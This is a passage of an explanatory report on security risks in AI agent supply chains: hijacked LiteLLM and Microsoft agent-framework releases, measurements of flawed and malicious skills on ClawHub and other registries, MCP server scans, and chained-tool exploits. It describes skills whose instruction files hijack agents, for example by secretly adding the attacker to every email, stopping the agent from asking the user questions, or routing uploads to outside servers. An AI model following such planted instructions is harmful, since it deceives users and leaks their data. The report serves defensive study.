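The container images that had protected users in March now carried the malware, because the pipeline built both the images and the PyPI package from the attacker's code. The pipeline also labeled the malicious image `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable`. These labels can be moved from one image to another, so a server set to use `main-stable` could receive the malware the next time it fetched the image, even if its operators had changed nothing. Customers who used LiteLLM's separate registry for enterprise releases were unaffected.

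### Why the repairs after March did not help

After March, LiteLLM's Dholakia and Jaff planned to run security scans and publishing in separate environments, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing keys. They also began moving to PyPI's Trusted Publisher system, which gives an approved pipeline a short-lived credential for each release, so there is no permanent token to steal. LiteLLM also started signing its container images and announced that it was adding build provenance (LiteLLM (2026)), a record that helps users confirm that a release came from the project.

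These measures address attacks in which someone steals a token and uploads a package from elsewhere, as happened in March. The October attacker didn't need to do that because the release came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, which could publish and sign it as usual. A user who checked only the signature would have accepted it.

The weak points were an exposed key that nobody had revoked and an agent's token with far more permissions than the agent needed. Separate build environments don't protect against someone who can rewrite the build. The approval rules partly worked, because they forced the attacker to use a more conspicuous method. But the owner's token could override those rules, and nobody responded to the change before the release went out about half an hour later.

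Many companies are now building for themselves the kind of platform that held the token. The insurer's team might give its own coding agent an administrator's token because that is quicker than working out which permissions it needs. If that token leaked, an attacker could change the claims agent's code directly, even if every outside package in it were clean.

LiteLLM's explanation changed during the investigation. Early on October 23, PyTorchKR reported that the company believed the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server exposed to the internet. Later that day, Wang instead blamed the leaked master key and acknowledged that some earlier updates had been wrong. Security teams often have to act on such early reports, which identify the affected versions more reliably than the cause.

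### November: two false releases of Microsoft's package

At 20:35 UTC on November 17, somebody uploaded a malicious version of agent-framework, 1.26.1, followed 33 minutes later by another, 1.26.2. Read (2026) analysed both for the security company Wiz in *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*. Microsoft's public code had no matching release, and some of the files that normally accompany a release were missing. Read takes this as a sign that the attacker built 1.26.1 elsewhere and uploaded it directly to PyPI, as happened with LiteLLM in March.

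KBY Technologies reports that the first version had already disappeared when the second was released. If so, whoever removed it had not yet cut off the attacker's access. The second version used different file names, so a team that searched only for the old ones would have missed it. Both versions kept the genuine core of the framework, so agents still worked normally and their developers had no reason to investigate.

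The malware focused on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on build servers. It looked for environment variables with words such as "TOKEN", "SECRET" or "OPENAI" in their names, read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs, and copied credential files for Git, Docker, Hugging Face and other services. It also requested the temporary identity tokens that Azure can give a program so that its developers don't have to store a password. It requested these tokens for 12 services, including Azure's store for secrets, and version 1.26.2 added a similar request for automated jobs on GitHub. A team that had removed every stored password from its agent could therefore still have been exposed.

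Some of these attempts probably failed. According to KBY Technologies, JFrog found that the malware's request for one type of Azure token was malformed and would not have worked. Another security company, StepSecurity, had not confirmed that the malware obtained any new token.

The malware sent the stolen data to a free public service for testing web requests, which accepts at most 100 requests per address. Wiz confirmed that the service captured no more than 50, which is the closest thing to a count of actual thefts in any of the three cases. Those requests may have come from fewer than 50 machines, because the malware could send one each time Python started, but each could contain dozens of working credentials.

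That limit looks plausible for a package of this size. Read reports that it gets about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly four a minute. That rate would give about 180 downloads in 45 minutes, and some of those would have been of older, clean versions.

Sources again differ slightly on when the attack ended. KBY Technologies cites an estimate that both versions were gone by about 21:20, while Read says only that they were unavailable as of 21:30.

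| Malicious release | First available (UTC) | Withdrawn (UTC) | Time live |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, PyPI | March 24, 10:39 and 10:52 | Disputed; deleted by 16:00 | 40 to 46 minutes reported, possibly longer |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, PyPI | October 21, about 11:39 | 13:23 | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, container images | October 21, 11:46 | 14:20 | 2 hours 34 minutes |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 and 1.26.2, PyPI | November 17, 20:35 and 21:08 | Between about 21:20 and 21:30 | 45 to 55 minutes in total |

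By November 22, Microsoft had not explained how the attacker published under its name. KBY Technologies found only one public comment from Microsoft, which told the news site The Register that it had made some repositories private while it investigated. The Register suggested that someone had accessed an administrator's GitHub account, but nobody else had confirmed this. Another Microsoft package, durabletask, was attacked earlier in the year after someone stole its PyPI token. Wiz has not linked the two attacks.

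### Base rates, undetected attacks and losses

Three hijackings in eight months don't show how likely a given library is to be hijacked. To estimate that, one would need to know how many comparable libraries there are and how many of them attackers got into, and incident reports include neither number. The reports also come mostly from popular projects, which attract more attackers and more researchers who check each new release.

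It is hard to compare frameworks with in-house code using public incident reports, because outsiders can examine a hijacked public package and publish what they find, while attacks on private code and bugs in it rarely become public. These reports therefore make third-party code look worse relative to in-house code than it is, though nobody can say by how much.

Some attacks probably go unnoticed. FutureSearch caught the March malware because a bug crashed a computer, and a more careful attacker would have avoided the crash. In October, the attacker had owner-level access to LiteLLM's repositories for 11 days before publishing anything. An attacker who only wanted to read private code or collect keys could have stopped there, and no public release would have alerted anyone. Researchers have found malicious skills on public registries but may have missed others, because their searches detect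 only what they are designed to recognise.

The losses are also largely unknown. FutureSearch reported minimal damage and no leak of user data, but that is one company's account of its own case. Ten days after the October attack, Neely (2026) wrote in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* that nobody yet knew how many systems had installed the release. Neely added that the most detailed analysis of the malware came from a company that sells protection against such attacks. That is a reason to be careful with a vendor's estimates of the harm an attack did, though not to doubt the company's description of the code, which other researchers can check.

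Even the victims may not know what was stolen. A thief can keep a stolen key for months before using it, and by then the company may be unable to tell how the thief got it. LiteLLM therefore advised affected users in March to treat every credential on the machine as compromised. For the insurer, that would mean replacing the keys to the claims system and both model providers, then searching months of access logs for times when anyone other than its own staff or agent opened patients' records.

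## Registry measurements: accidental flaws in published skills and frameworks

Incident reports only cover attacks that somebody noticed. Researchers can look for accidental flaws more systematically by downloading everything in a public registry and checking it. Li and colleagues did this for all 48,682 skills on ClawHub. They scanned every skill automatically, reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and ran samples to see which flaws an attacker could use. They left out skills written to do harm.

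They assumed that the attacker, like someone writing to the insurer, can only plant text for the agent to read but can study the skill's published code first.

### From source to sink: a dose calculator

Li and colleagues searched for skills in which outside data can flow from a source to a sink without passing through a sanitizer. Suppose the insurer's letter-summarising skill includes a script that calculates total doses. If a doctor prescribes 250 mg twice a day for 14 days, the agent passes `250 * 2 * 14` to the script, which returns 7000.

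```
expression = text supplied by the agent                      # source
stop unless expression has only digits, spaces and + - * /   # sanitizer
print(eval(expression))                                      # sink
```

Python's `eval` runs the text it receives as code, which makes it a quick way to do arithmetic. The check on the second line stops the script before it runs other code that text in a letter has led the agent to pass along.

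### Checking the scanner by hand

Scanning for `eval` is easy, but it is harder to determine automatically whether a check is effective or where a value came from. Li and colleagues therefore designed their scanner to flag too much, then spent about two person-months reviewing the results.

| What the scanner looked for | Flagged | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation section says to download a script and run it at once | 202 | 192 | 95.0% |
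| Package with a known CVE, which the skill loads when it runs | 1,419 | 627 | 44.2% |
| The same, and agent input reaches the vulnerable function | 1,419 | 47 | 3.3% |
| Dangerous path in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 | 37.1% |
| Password or key printed to the screen | 433 | 22 | 5.1% |

The scanner did well when the wording alone was enough to identify a flaw, as with the installation instructions. It did badly with printed credentials because it couldn't distinguish a password from a harmless setting such as a host name. Printing a password is riskier in an agent than in an ordinary program because the output goes back into the conversation, where an instruction hidden in a later letter could get the agent to reveal it.

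Human reviewers also found some cases hard to judge. Two of the researchers separately labelled all 848 possible flaws in the skills' own code. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Most of their disagreements were about whether the agent or the person running it sets a particular environment variable, which determines whether an attacker could influence that variable.

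The confirmed counts are minimums. The scanner initially skipped two types of JavaScript file. Adding them revealed 32 more skills with exploitable code, which Li and colleagues report separately from the 315. For printed credentials, a sample of the flagged skills they hadn't reviewed individually suggests about 125 more leaks.

### How copied lists spread old versions

Most skills don't declare any dependencies. The scanner could work out exact package versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of these (49.6%) used a version with a known CVE. Those 1,555 are only 3.2% of the registry.

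Of the affected skills, 78.3% contained at least one publicly known CVE when they were published. In these cases, the flaw had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed release nearly always existed. Li and colleagues contrast this with earlier research on npm, where 93% of vulnerabilities entered programs before anyone had disclosed them.

The 78.3% is probably too high, because when an author lists a package without a version, the scanner picks one, and a user who installs the skill may get a different one. Among skills whose authors had specified the vulnerable version, the share was 57.1%.

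Many of the old versions came from copied lists. Python's installer has a command, `pip freeze`, that lists every package on a computer with its exact version. This is a convenient way to produce a dependency file, but the list includes packages the skill never uses. Five authors published such lists from their operating systems, and these contained 1,158 of the registry's 1,350 vulnerable Python pins. One author copied a single 127-line list into 40 skills, and those copies account for 1,092 of the pins, about four-fifths of the total.

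Skill authors rarely replaced the vulnerable dependencies, even when they updated the skills themselves. When Li and colleagues checked the affected skills again after six months, 55% had a new version. Yet 88.7% of the vulnerable dependencies they could recheck were still there, and skill authors had upgraded or removed only 1.7%.

### Most of the outdated packages are out of reach

An old package is harmless if the skill never uses the faulty part. Li and colleagues counted 21,012 combinations of a skill and a known vulnerability, and the skill loaded the affected package at runtime in only 24% of them. In the rest, the package was there for development or testing, or was listed but never used.

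Even a package that the skill loads may be safe in practice. Three skills in the sandbox tests used a version of Pillow, an image library, with a flaw in a function for calculations on images. None of the three called that function. Across the registry, agent input could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 affected skills, or 3.0%. (The table above gives 3.3% because it divides by the 1,419 cases that went to manual review.)

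Most of the 47 had fairly mild flaws. Fifteen could leak a password only if a particular configuration file existed on the machine. Only five had the kinds of flaws most useful for attacking an agent, such as those that let an attacker run code or read files outside the intended folder.

The 3.0% figure may not apply to the insurer's own agent. One of the three most common reachable flaws was an infinite loop in PyPDF2, a library for reading PDF files. The insurer's document reader opens every PDF that arrives, so a PDF parsing flaw is much more likely to be reachable there than a flaw in a typical skill's dependency. An infinite loop wouldn't expose any medical records, but it could stop the agent from processing letters overnight.

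### Flaws in the skills' own code

The 315 skills with confirmed flaws in their own code make up only 0.6% of the registry, but these flaws are much easier to reach than those in dependencies. Li and colleagues tested 22 flagged flaws in skills' own code in a sandbox, using harmless test code and fake credentials, and exploited 21 from start to finish. The remaining attempt, on a database flaw, failed because the skill's own check rejected the input. They could not exploit any of the 14 dependency flaws they tested the same way.

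A skill's scripts receive the agent's input directly, whereas a vulnerable function in a library is often several steps away, on a path the skill never takes. One e-book skill sends excerpts to a language model, asks it for a Python function that finds the chapters, and runs whatever code it returns. Instructions hidden in a book could make the model add harmful code to the function, even if every part of the skill works as designed.

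In 81 of the flagged skills, the instruction file had the agent pass text from users or outside sources to the vulnerable script. A team that writes its own script can make the same mistake, and a scan for outdated packages won't find it.

The 21 out of 22 figure is a weaker estimate than it looks. Li and colleagues chose many of the cases to cover different types of flaw, so the sample wasn't random. A test program also supplied the input in place of an agent. A real agent might rewrite the attacker's text or never run the script.

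### A live agent and its shell

To account for the model's behaviour, Li and colleagues gave 200 of the flagged skills to an agent running GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They planted harmless test code in content the agent had to process, such as a field for a destination city. They tested each skill three times with the code alone and three times with an added instruction to pass the field on unchanged.

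The test code ran in 97 of the 200 skills, or 48.5%. But in 95 of those 97, the agent's own shell ran it before the skill started. A shell is a program that interprets typed commands, and certain sequences of characters make it run another command first and insert the result. The agent had copied the planted text into its command line without the quotation marks that would have made the shell treat it as plain text. This can happen without a flaw in the skill, and the manual review could not confirm a flaw in 56 of the 97 skills.

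Li and colleagues then reran the 97 skills with two versions of the agent's command tool. One still used a shell. The other took a program name and a list of arguments and passed them on without interpreting them.

| Command tool | Skills in which the test code ran |
|---|---|
| With a shell | 92 of 97 (94.8%) |
| Without a shell | 10 of 97 (10.3%) |

In the remaining 10 skills, or 5.0% of the original 200, the planted text reached a real flaw in the skill itself. The manual review had confirmed all 10. The true share may be somewhat higher, because in 18 other skills the planted text reached the vulnerable code but a missing package prevented the code from running.

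This fix takes little work. A team with an in-house loop can make the change itself in the part of the agent that runs tools, without touching any skill. The agent loses some convenience because it can no longer join several commands in one line. The fix doesn't help with the 10 skills whose own code was at fault.

It is hard to say how far these rates apply elsewhere. Li and colleagues studied one registry and used GPT-4o mini, which is old and much weaker than the models in current agents. They also tried GPT-4o, a stronger model of the same generation, on five skills. It refused values that were recognisably code, even when told to pass them on, but let through harmful values that looked like ordinary arguments. A newer model might refuse more, but this experiment can't show how many. The shell problem doesn't depend on a particular model, because it arises whenever an agent puts untrusted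 text into a shell command without escaping it.

The 48.5% comes from a sample in which every skill had a scanner alert and every trial included an attack, so it also isn't the share of all skills that an attacker could exploit. The shell route also worked in skills with no confirmed flaw, so it would probably work in many unflagged skills, but Li and colleagues didn't test any.

### Security advisories for frameworks and other packages

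For frameworks, the best evidence comes from published flaws. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, collected 295 security advisories that GitHub published between January 2025 and January 2026. They searched for words such as "langchain", "openai" and "mcp", then looked at what each of the 133 affected packages did.

Keyword searches like this pick up a lot of unrelated material. Thirty-three of the packages had little to do with language models. The problem is worse in searches for MCP alone, because other technologies share the abbreviation. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities (2026)* starts with 119 CVE records and keeps only 24. In the GitHub data, the 84 packages that focused mainly on language models, including LangChain and LiteLLM, accounted for 226 of the advisories.

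The most common types of flaw let an attacker insert code or commands, or supply data that runs code when a program loads it. Shifat and colleagues found no new type of programming error specific to language models, but the way an attacker can reach the error differs. In one advisory they describe, text in a prompt influences the arguments that a model gives to a tool, and the tool passes them to a command without checking them.

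Shifat and colleagues labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with a standard list of risks for language-model applications. Supply-chain risk was the most common label, applied to 44 advisories, followed by excessive agency (giving a model too much power to act) at 20 and prompt injection at 18. Many advisories had more than one label. The supply-chain label covers weaknesses in any outside model, tool or package, so for a team that installs a framework, almost any flaw in it qualifies, even if no attack occurred.

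About 65% of the entries were rated high or critical, and about 80% had a fix when the researchers collected the data. The 80% isn't comparable to the 1.7% of vulnerable dependencies that skill authors had upgraded or removed, because it measures whether maintainers released a fix, not whether developers adopted it. Nearly all the old packages in ClawHub skills also had a fixed version, but the skill authors hadn't adopted it.

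These numbers don't rank frameworks by safety, because popular projects get more scrutiny and careful ones publish more of the flaws they find. A little-used framework with no advisories may be well written, or nobody may have examined it. Shifat and colleagues counted only disclosed flaws and didn't adjust for how much code a package has or how many people use it.

### A census of MCP servers

The registry for MCP servers is easier to study as a whole. For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) downloaded the entire official registry in August 2026. It had 21,643 servers, and source code was available for 14,353 of them. A scanner searched that code for 31 patterns associated with eight kinds of weakness.

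Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them to be real. The share varied a lot. It was 93% for dependencies without a fixed version, which a scanner can simply read from a file, but only 17% for command injection, where the scanner has to know what happens to a value later. To correct for this, Kraishan multiplied the observed share of servers by the share of findings that were real:

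```
corrected share = (servers flagged / servers scanned) × precision

open to unauthenticated users:  1,373 / 14,353 × 30/42 = 6.8%
command injection:                152 / 14,353 ×  7/42 = 0.18%
```

Correction lowered the share of servers with at least one high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Nearly all of the corrected figure came from the first type in the calculation, where the code accepts network connections from any machine, lets any website call the server, or turns authentication off. The code alone can't show whether a firewall blocks outsiders anyway. Kraishan labelled the findings alone, so there is no measure of how often a second reviewer would have agreed.

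In *Exposed by Design* (2026), the independent researcher Padilla tested live servers instead. Of the 414 reachable over the internet, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, a standard way to control access, and the tests found 68 flaws serious enough to report. This is consistent with the much lower figure from the registry, because Padilla looked for servers exposed to the internet, whereas many servers in the registry run only on the user's own computer. Some public servers may also be open on purpose.

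In the registry's history, 40.6% of the 8,900 servers with more than one version had changed their description, address or similar details while keeping the same identifiers. Most of these changes were probably harmless, and many only reworded a description. But 370 servers had moved to a different internet host under the same name, and the protocol doesn't notify existing users. The registry also doesn't record the descriptions of individual tools, so it would show no difference if the vendor of the insurer's diagnosis-code server changed one.

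Kraishan examined each server as a unit, and scanners often examine each tool separately. Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, looked for flaws that appear only when an agent uses several tools in sequence. In their main example, one tool writes files and another runs commands after checking them for forbidden words. The second tool doesn't check the contents of the files it runs, so an attacker can use the first tool to put a forbidden command in a file and the second to run it, even though both tools work as intended.

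In a sample of 100 servers, Zha and colleagues confirmed 19 flaws of this kind by running them in a sandbox. When they ran only the last tool in each sequence, none of the 19 attacks worked. A team that reviews its tools one at a time could miss all 19 flaws.

### What vulnerability counts say about risk

Published figures for MCP servers vary so widely that they could support very different conclusions. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) ran existing scanners on a very large collection of servers. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for the security company TrendAI, Oliveira and Fiser used language models to search about 19,000 code repositories.

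| Source | Result before checking | Result of manual checks |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Scanners rated 96.89% of servers risky | Less than half of sampled alerts were real |
| Kraishan | 11.1% of servers had a high-severity finding | About 7.6% after correction |
| Oliveira and Fiser | 17,558 possible flaws | 93 of 2,287 sampled flaws were exploitable |
| Zha and colleagues | 27,123 possible flaws in 10,121 servers | 124 of 150 sampled reports worked in a sandbox |

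The researchers used different collections of servers and different definitions of a flaw, so the rows don't measure the same thing. Oliveira and Fiser, for example, chose not to count missing authentication, which makes up most of Kraishan's total. A raw count mainly reflects what a scanner looks for and how readily it raises an alert. It becomes useful once someone has checked a random sample of the alerts and published the share that were real flaws.

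Some of these percentages are also easy to misread because of their denominators. Oliveira and Fiser multiplied the number of repositories by 93/2,287, a share of alerts, to estimate that about 4% of repositories, or 770, have an exploitable flaw. One repository can have several alerts or none, so this calculation doesn't give the number of vulnerable repositories. The 49.6% of ClawHub skills with vulnerable dependencies leaves out the large majority of skills, whose versions the scanner couldn't determine.

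Even a correct count of flaws is a weak guide to expected harm, which also depends on whether an attacker can reach the flaw, whether anyone tries, and what the agent has access to. In a set of 264 ClawHub skills with exploitable code, Li and colleagues found that 46% read a secret and used the network in the same code. A single successful attack on such a skill could steal a key and send it out over the network. The same flaw would be much less serious in a skill with no secrets or network access.

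Counts still help in deciding what to repair first. The insurer could start with anything that handles text from letters: the document reader, the scripts in its skills, and the tool that runs commands. Programs that accept network connections, such as the LiteLLM gateway, would come next. The team can leave packages that the agent never loads until later, or remove them. Removing them also gives a future hijacker fewer ways to get in.

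A low CVE count doesn't protect the insurer from a hijacked release. When LiteLLM 1.82.8 appeared on March 24, a CVE scanner had nothing to match it against because nobody had reported it yet. The scanner would also find no CVEs in a control loop the insurer's team wrote last week, however many mistakes it contained, because the public catalogue doesn't cover private code.

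## Registry measurements: skills published to do harm

Li and colleagues studied accidental flaws, while other researchers have looked for skills intended to cause harm. Published figures range from about 0.1% of skills to almost half, mostly because the teams counted different things.

### The campaign on ClawHub

In early 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. ClawHub's skills extend OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, often with access to their email, calendars and messages.

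The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation with a "Prerequisites" section that listed another program to install first. Windows users got a program that could record keystrokes, packed in a password-protected archive that antivirus software can't scan. Mac users got a terminal command that installed Atomic Stealer, malware that copies saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent Atomic Stealer for $500 to $1,000 a month.

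The malicious skills were most often disguised as cryptocurrency tools (111 skills), followed by YouTube utilities (57). Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, so a typo could lead a user to malware.

The six malicious skills outside the campaign worked differently. Two appeared to search a prediction market, but a line buried in their code gave an attacker control of the computer during the search. A weather skill sent the agent's configuration file, including its credentials, to an outside address.

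By February 16, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi's count had risen to 824. The new disguises included PDF tools, which the insurer's developers might well have searched for, and fake security scanners.

### What ClawHub changed

Before the campaign, publishing a skill was easy. Koi says attackers usually target a growing registry with permissive rules, and argues that manual review can't keep up with more than 2,000 skills. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write in *Context Matters* that skill marketplaces now scan their listings automatically, after reports of malicious skills.

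In February, ClawHub began sending its skills to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service (The Hacker News, 2026). According to OpenClaw, ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill's files and checks whether VirusTotal has already analysed them. If not, it uploads the whole skill, and a language model reads the instruction file and scripts and summarises what they do. ClawHub approves skills that VirusTotal rates benign, adds a warning to suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub had added its own language-model detector by March.

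OpenClaw warned that the scans were "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any virus signature. Rescanning can also miss threats from skills that link to malware, like those in ClawHavoc, because an attacker can replace the linked program without changing the skill or its fingerprint.

### Confirming malice by running the skill

The most careful early count comes from two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which index skills stored on GitHub. Liu, Chen and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from them in January 2026 for *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026). They searched the scripts and instruction files for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading API keys or downloading and running a script. They also used the language model GPT-5.2 to check the instructions, because harmful directions can take many forms. This left 4,287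 possibly malicious skills.

They then ran each candidate in an isolated container that held fake API and SSH keys and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls. They ran each one three to five times with different inputs. In 762 cases they saw at least one warning sign, such as a fake key leaving the container or a connection to an address that the skill's documentation didn't mention.

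Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 skills, comparing what each did with its documentation. They counted a skill as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. That left 157 skills, or 0.16% of the original collection. Most of the other 605 were harmless tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a network's defences.

Liu and colleagues reported all 157 skills to the registries, which removed them. The removals, which the researchers treat as independent confirmation, are fairly weak evidence, since a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malicious.

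The count of 157 is also a minimum. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If that rate holds across all 4,130, they missed about 80. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code that waits for some condition and didn't run within the 60-second limit, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it was harmful.

### Data thieves and agent hijackers

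Liu and colleagues divide most of the malicious skills into two types. The 110 "data thieves" download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. The 16 "agent hijackers" contain instructions that override the agent's safety rules or the user's wishes. One email skill contained instructions to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of every message without asking or telling the user. Another skill's instructions barred the agent from using its tool for asking the user questions.

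Eight skills did both and 23 did neither. An odds ratio shows how strongly the two techniques avoid each other, with 1 meaning no relationship:

```
odds ratio = (both × neither) / (download only × override only)
           = (8 × 23) / (110 × 16)
           ≈ 0.1
```

Liu and colleagues conclude that there are two distinct kinds of attacker, who call for different defences. The two types are useful descriptions, but the evidence that attackers specialise in one or the other depends heavily on one publisher's template. That publisher produced 85 of the 157 skills, or 54.1%. Each impersonated a different brand, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines, including a promise about keeping the user's credentials safe. Of these, 83 combined outside code with credential theft. If none of the 83 also used the override technique, leaving them out raises the odds ratio to about 0.4, and so few skills remain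 that chance could explain why it is still below 1.

### Why the harm is often in the instruction file

*Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes a code channel, where the attacker hides a malicious script, from an instruction channel, where the attacker puts directions in text that the agent reads and follows. Liu and colleagues found 632 individual security problems, of which 532 (84.2%) were in instruction files and 8.5% were in executable code.

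This works because a skill's instruction file affects what the agent does, which a package's documentation normally doesn't. Li and colleagues explain that an agent's software doesn't run a skill's installation script automatically, but the model reads the instruction file every time it uses the skill. An attacker can therefore write a command in the instructions and let the agent run it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes how the attacker can present stealing credentials as setting up a login, or collecting files as synchronising the agent's context. These look to the agent like ordinary steps in the user's task.

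Sometimes neither a skill's instructions nor its code looks malicious alone. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill whose instructions require the agent to run a "backup" script after editing a presentation. The script uploads whatever file it receives to an outside server. Many legitimate scripts upload files, so a code scanner can't detect that this one will receive a confidential presentation, and the instructions mention only a backup. The same trick in the insurer's letter-summarising skill could send every patient's letter to a stranger.

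An attack may not need a script. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, found a stock-analysis skill that contained written instructions for the agent to route its requests through a particular server. Whoever ran that server could read the requests and alter the replies.

Liu and colleagues classed only 209 of the 632 problems as instruction-level attacks, which rely on persuasion. At least 323 of the problems in instruction files, which make up the 84.2%, were therefore something else, such as a download command written into the setup steps. A scanner that reads commands in documentation could look for many of these. One publisher's template also accounts for 370 of the 632 problems, so the percentage partly reflects where that publisher put its commands.

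### Why the published counts disagree

Several other teams have published counts. Zhao and colleagues cite an audit by the security company Snyk, and Unit 42, a research group at Palo Alto Networks, cites one by Bitdefender. *SkillsMetric* (2026) gives instruction files a risk score. In an earlier paper, Liu and colleagues looked for security weaknesses, whether deliberate or accidental; Holzbauer and colleagues summarise the results.

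| Source | Sample | Date | Result | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu's earlier paper | 31,132 skills on skills.rest and skillsmp.com | Early 2026 | 26.1% | Vulnerable |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills on the same two registries | January 2026 | 157 (0.16%) | Malicious, confirmed by running them |
| Bitdefender | OpenClaw skills from the first weeks | Early February 2026 | About 17% | Malicious |
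| Koi | 2,857 ClawHub skills | Early 2026 | 341 (11.9%) | Malicious |
| Koi | More than 10,700 ClawHub skills | February 16, 2026 | 824 (about 8%) | Malicious |
| Snyk | 3,984 skills on ClawHub and skills.sh | Early 2026 | 1,467 (36.8%) | Any security problem |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Early 2026 | 76 (1.9%) | Malicious, confirmed |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | ClawHub's own scan results | March 2026 | 46.8% | Risky, according to scanners |
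| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 ClawHub skills | April 20, 2026 | 627 (0.9%) | Malicious, after manual review |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills on three marketplaces | Published June 2026 | 131 (0.1%) | Malicious, after manual review |
| *SkillsMetric* | 138,133 instruction files | Published August 2026 | 2,414 (1.75%) | Risky, by automatic score |

The share of skills a study flags depends most on how it defines the problem it is looking for. Liu's two papers used the same registries at about the same time, yet the share of vulnerable skills in one is about 160 times the share of malicious skills in the other. In *SkillsMetric*, the skills with the highest risk scores were mostly legitimate security tools, which contain the same kinds of commands as attacks.

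Holzbauer and colleagues took 2,887 pairs of a scanner-flagged skill and its GitHub repository and checked whether the repository's code and documentation explained what the skill did. Only 15 pairs (0.52%) still looked suspicious. This is good evidence that scanners raise many false alarms, but it doesn't show that only 0.52% of flagged skills are malicious, because an attacker can write a convincing repository. The check also required a GitHub repository, whereas ClawHub hosts its skills itself.

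Even people who read the same skill can disagree about whether it is malicious. Etteib and colleagues reviewed 359 flagged skills and judged 131 malicious, 80 to be tools for attacking other systems, and 27 harmless. They left 121 unresolved. Counting the attack tools as malicious would raise the total to 211. Forty-nine of the 131 malicious skills were barely disguised, some with words such as "stealer" in the title, and the researchers suspect that people published many of these for testing.

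Some of the skills Liu and colleagues counted may also be test material. One is a PowerPoint skill called "Full Upload Injected PPTX", which closely resembles the skill Zhao and colleagues attribute to a repository named "promptinject-agent-skills". That name suggests a research project more than a criminal campaign.

The size of the registry is also uncertain. Holzbauer and colleagues put ClawHub at 18,412 skills on March 9, while Li and colleagues collected 48,682 from a public mirror that month. The mirror may have kept skills that the site had removed. A given number of malicious skills would make up more than twice as large a share of the smaller total as of the larger one.

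Second-hand figures add further errors. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a figure of over 800 malicious skills as "roughly 20%" of ClawHub, but the 824 that Koi counted were about 8%. The table therefore includes only counts traceable to the team that made them.

Much of the remaining difference comes from a few prolific publishers. In the count by Zhao and colleagues, two publishers were responsible for 552 of the 627 malicious skills. Removing the largest sources from both the malicious skills and the total brings three very different results much closer together:

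| Source | Malicious share | Largest source | Share without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 11.9% | One campaign, 335 skills | 0.24% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.9% | Two publishers, 552 skills | 0.11% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.16% | One publisher, 85 skills | 0.07% |

The large campaigns were real, and users could have installed any of those skills. But attackers can easily copy a template, so the number of skills is a better measure of how often they published than of how many attackers there were.

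### Newer counts

Zhao and colleagues published the most recent large count in October 2026, using data from April. Their scanner flagged 2,473 candidates, which they ran in a sandbox with fake credentials. They then reviewed the evidence by hand and identified 627 malicious skills. When they checked ClawHub again on July 15, everything from the two main publishers was gone and only 23 of the 627 skills were still identifiable. ClawHub had labelled 19 of these malicious and four suspicious.

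That is encouraging, but it covers only skills that researchers had already found. The registries have also grown quickly. When Liu and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills as in January.

### Installs, thefts and undetected skills

None of these counts measures how many people lost data, and Koi published no figures for installations or victims. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) notes that ClawHub displays download counts, while skillsmp.com shows only stars, which measure popularity on GitHub. Even a download wouldn't prove a theft, since in the ClawHavoc campaign somebody still had to install the fake prerequisite. Researchers who see a skill send out a fake key have shown that it can steal keys, but not that it has stolen any from real users.

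The counts also leave out some attacks. *SkillsMetric* covered only instruction files, and Etteib and colleagues mainly looked for malicious instructions, so both could overlook a harmful script. Etteib and colleagues also examined each skill separately, so they could miss a harmless-looking skill that tells the agent to install a malicious one. Skills that companies share privately don't appear in any of these samples.

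A harmless skill can also become malicious after it has been counted. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could have taken over, affecting 121 skills listed on marketplaces. One of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations. If the insurer had installed it, its patients' letters would have been exposed to whoever took over the repository, even though the original author meant no harm.

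## Training experiments: hidden behaviour inherited from models and data

An attacker who tampers with a model's training can hide harmful behaviour in its weights, where a reviewer can't read it the way they could read the instructions or code in a malicious skill. Any agent that uses the model inherits the behaviour, regardless of the agent's own code. Almost all the evidence for this comes from experiments in which researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

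### How a backdoor gets into a model

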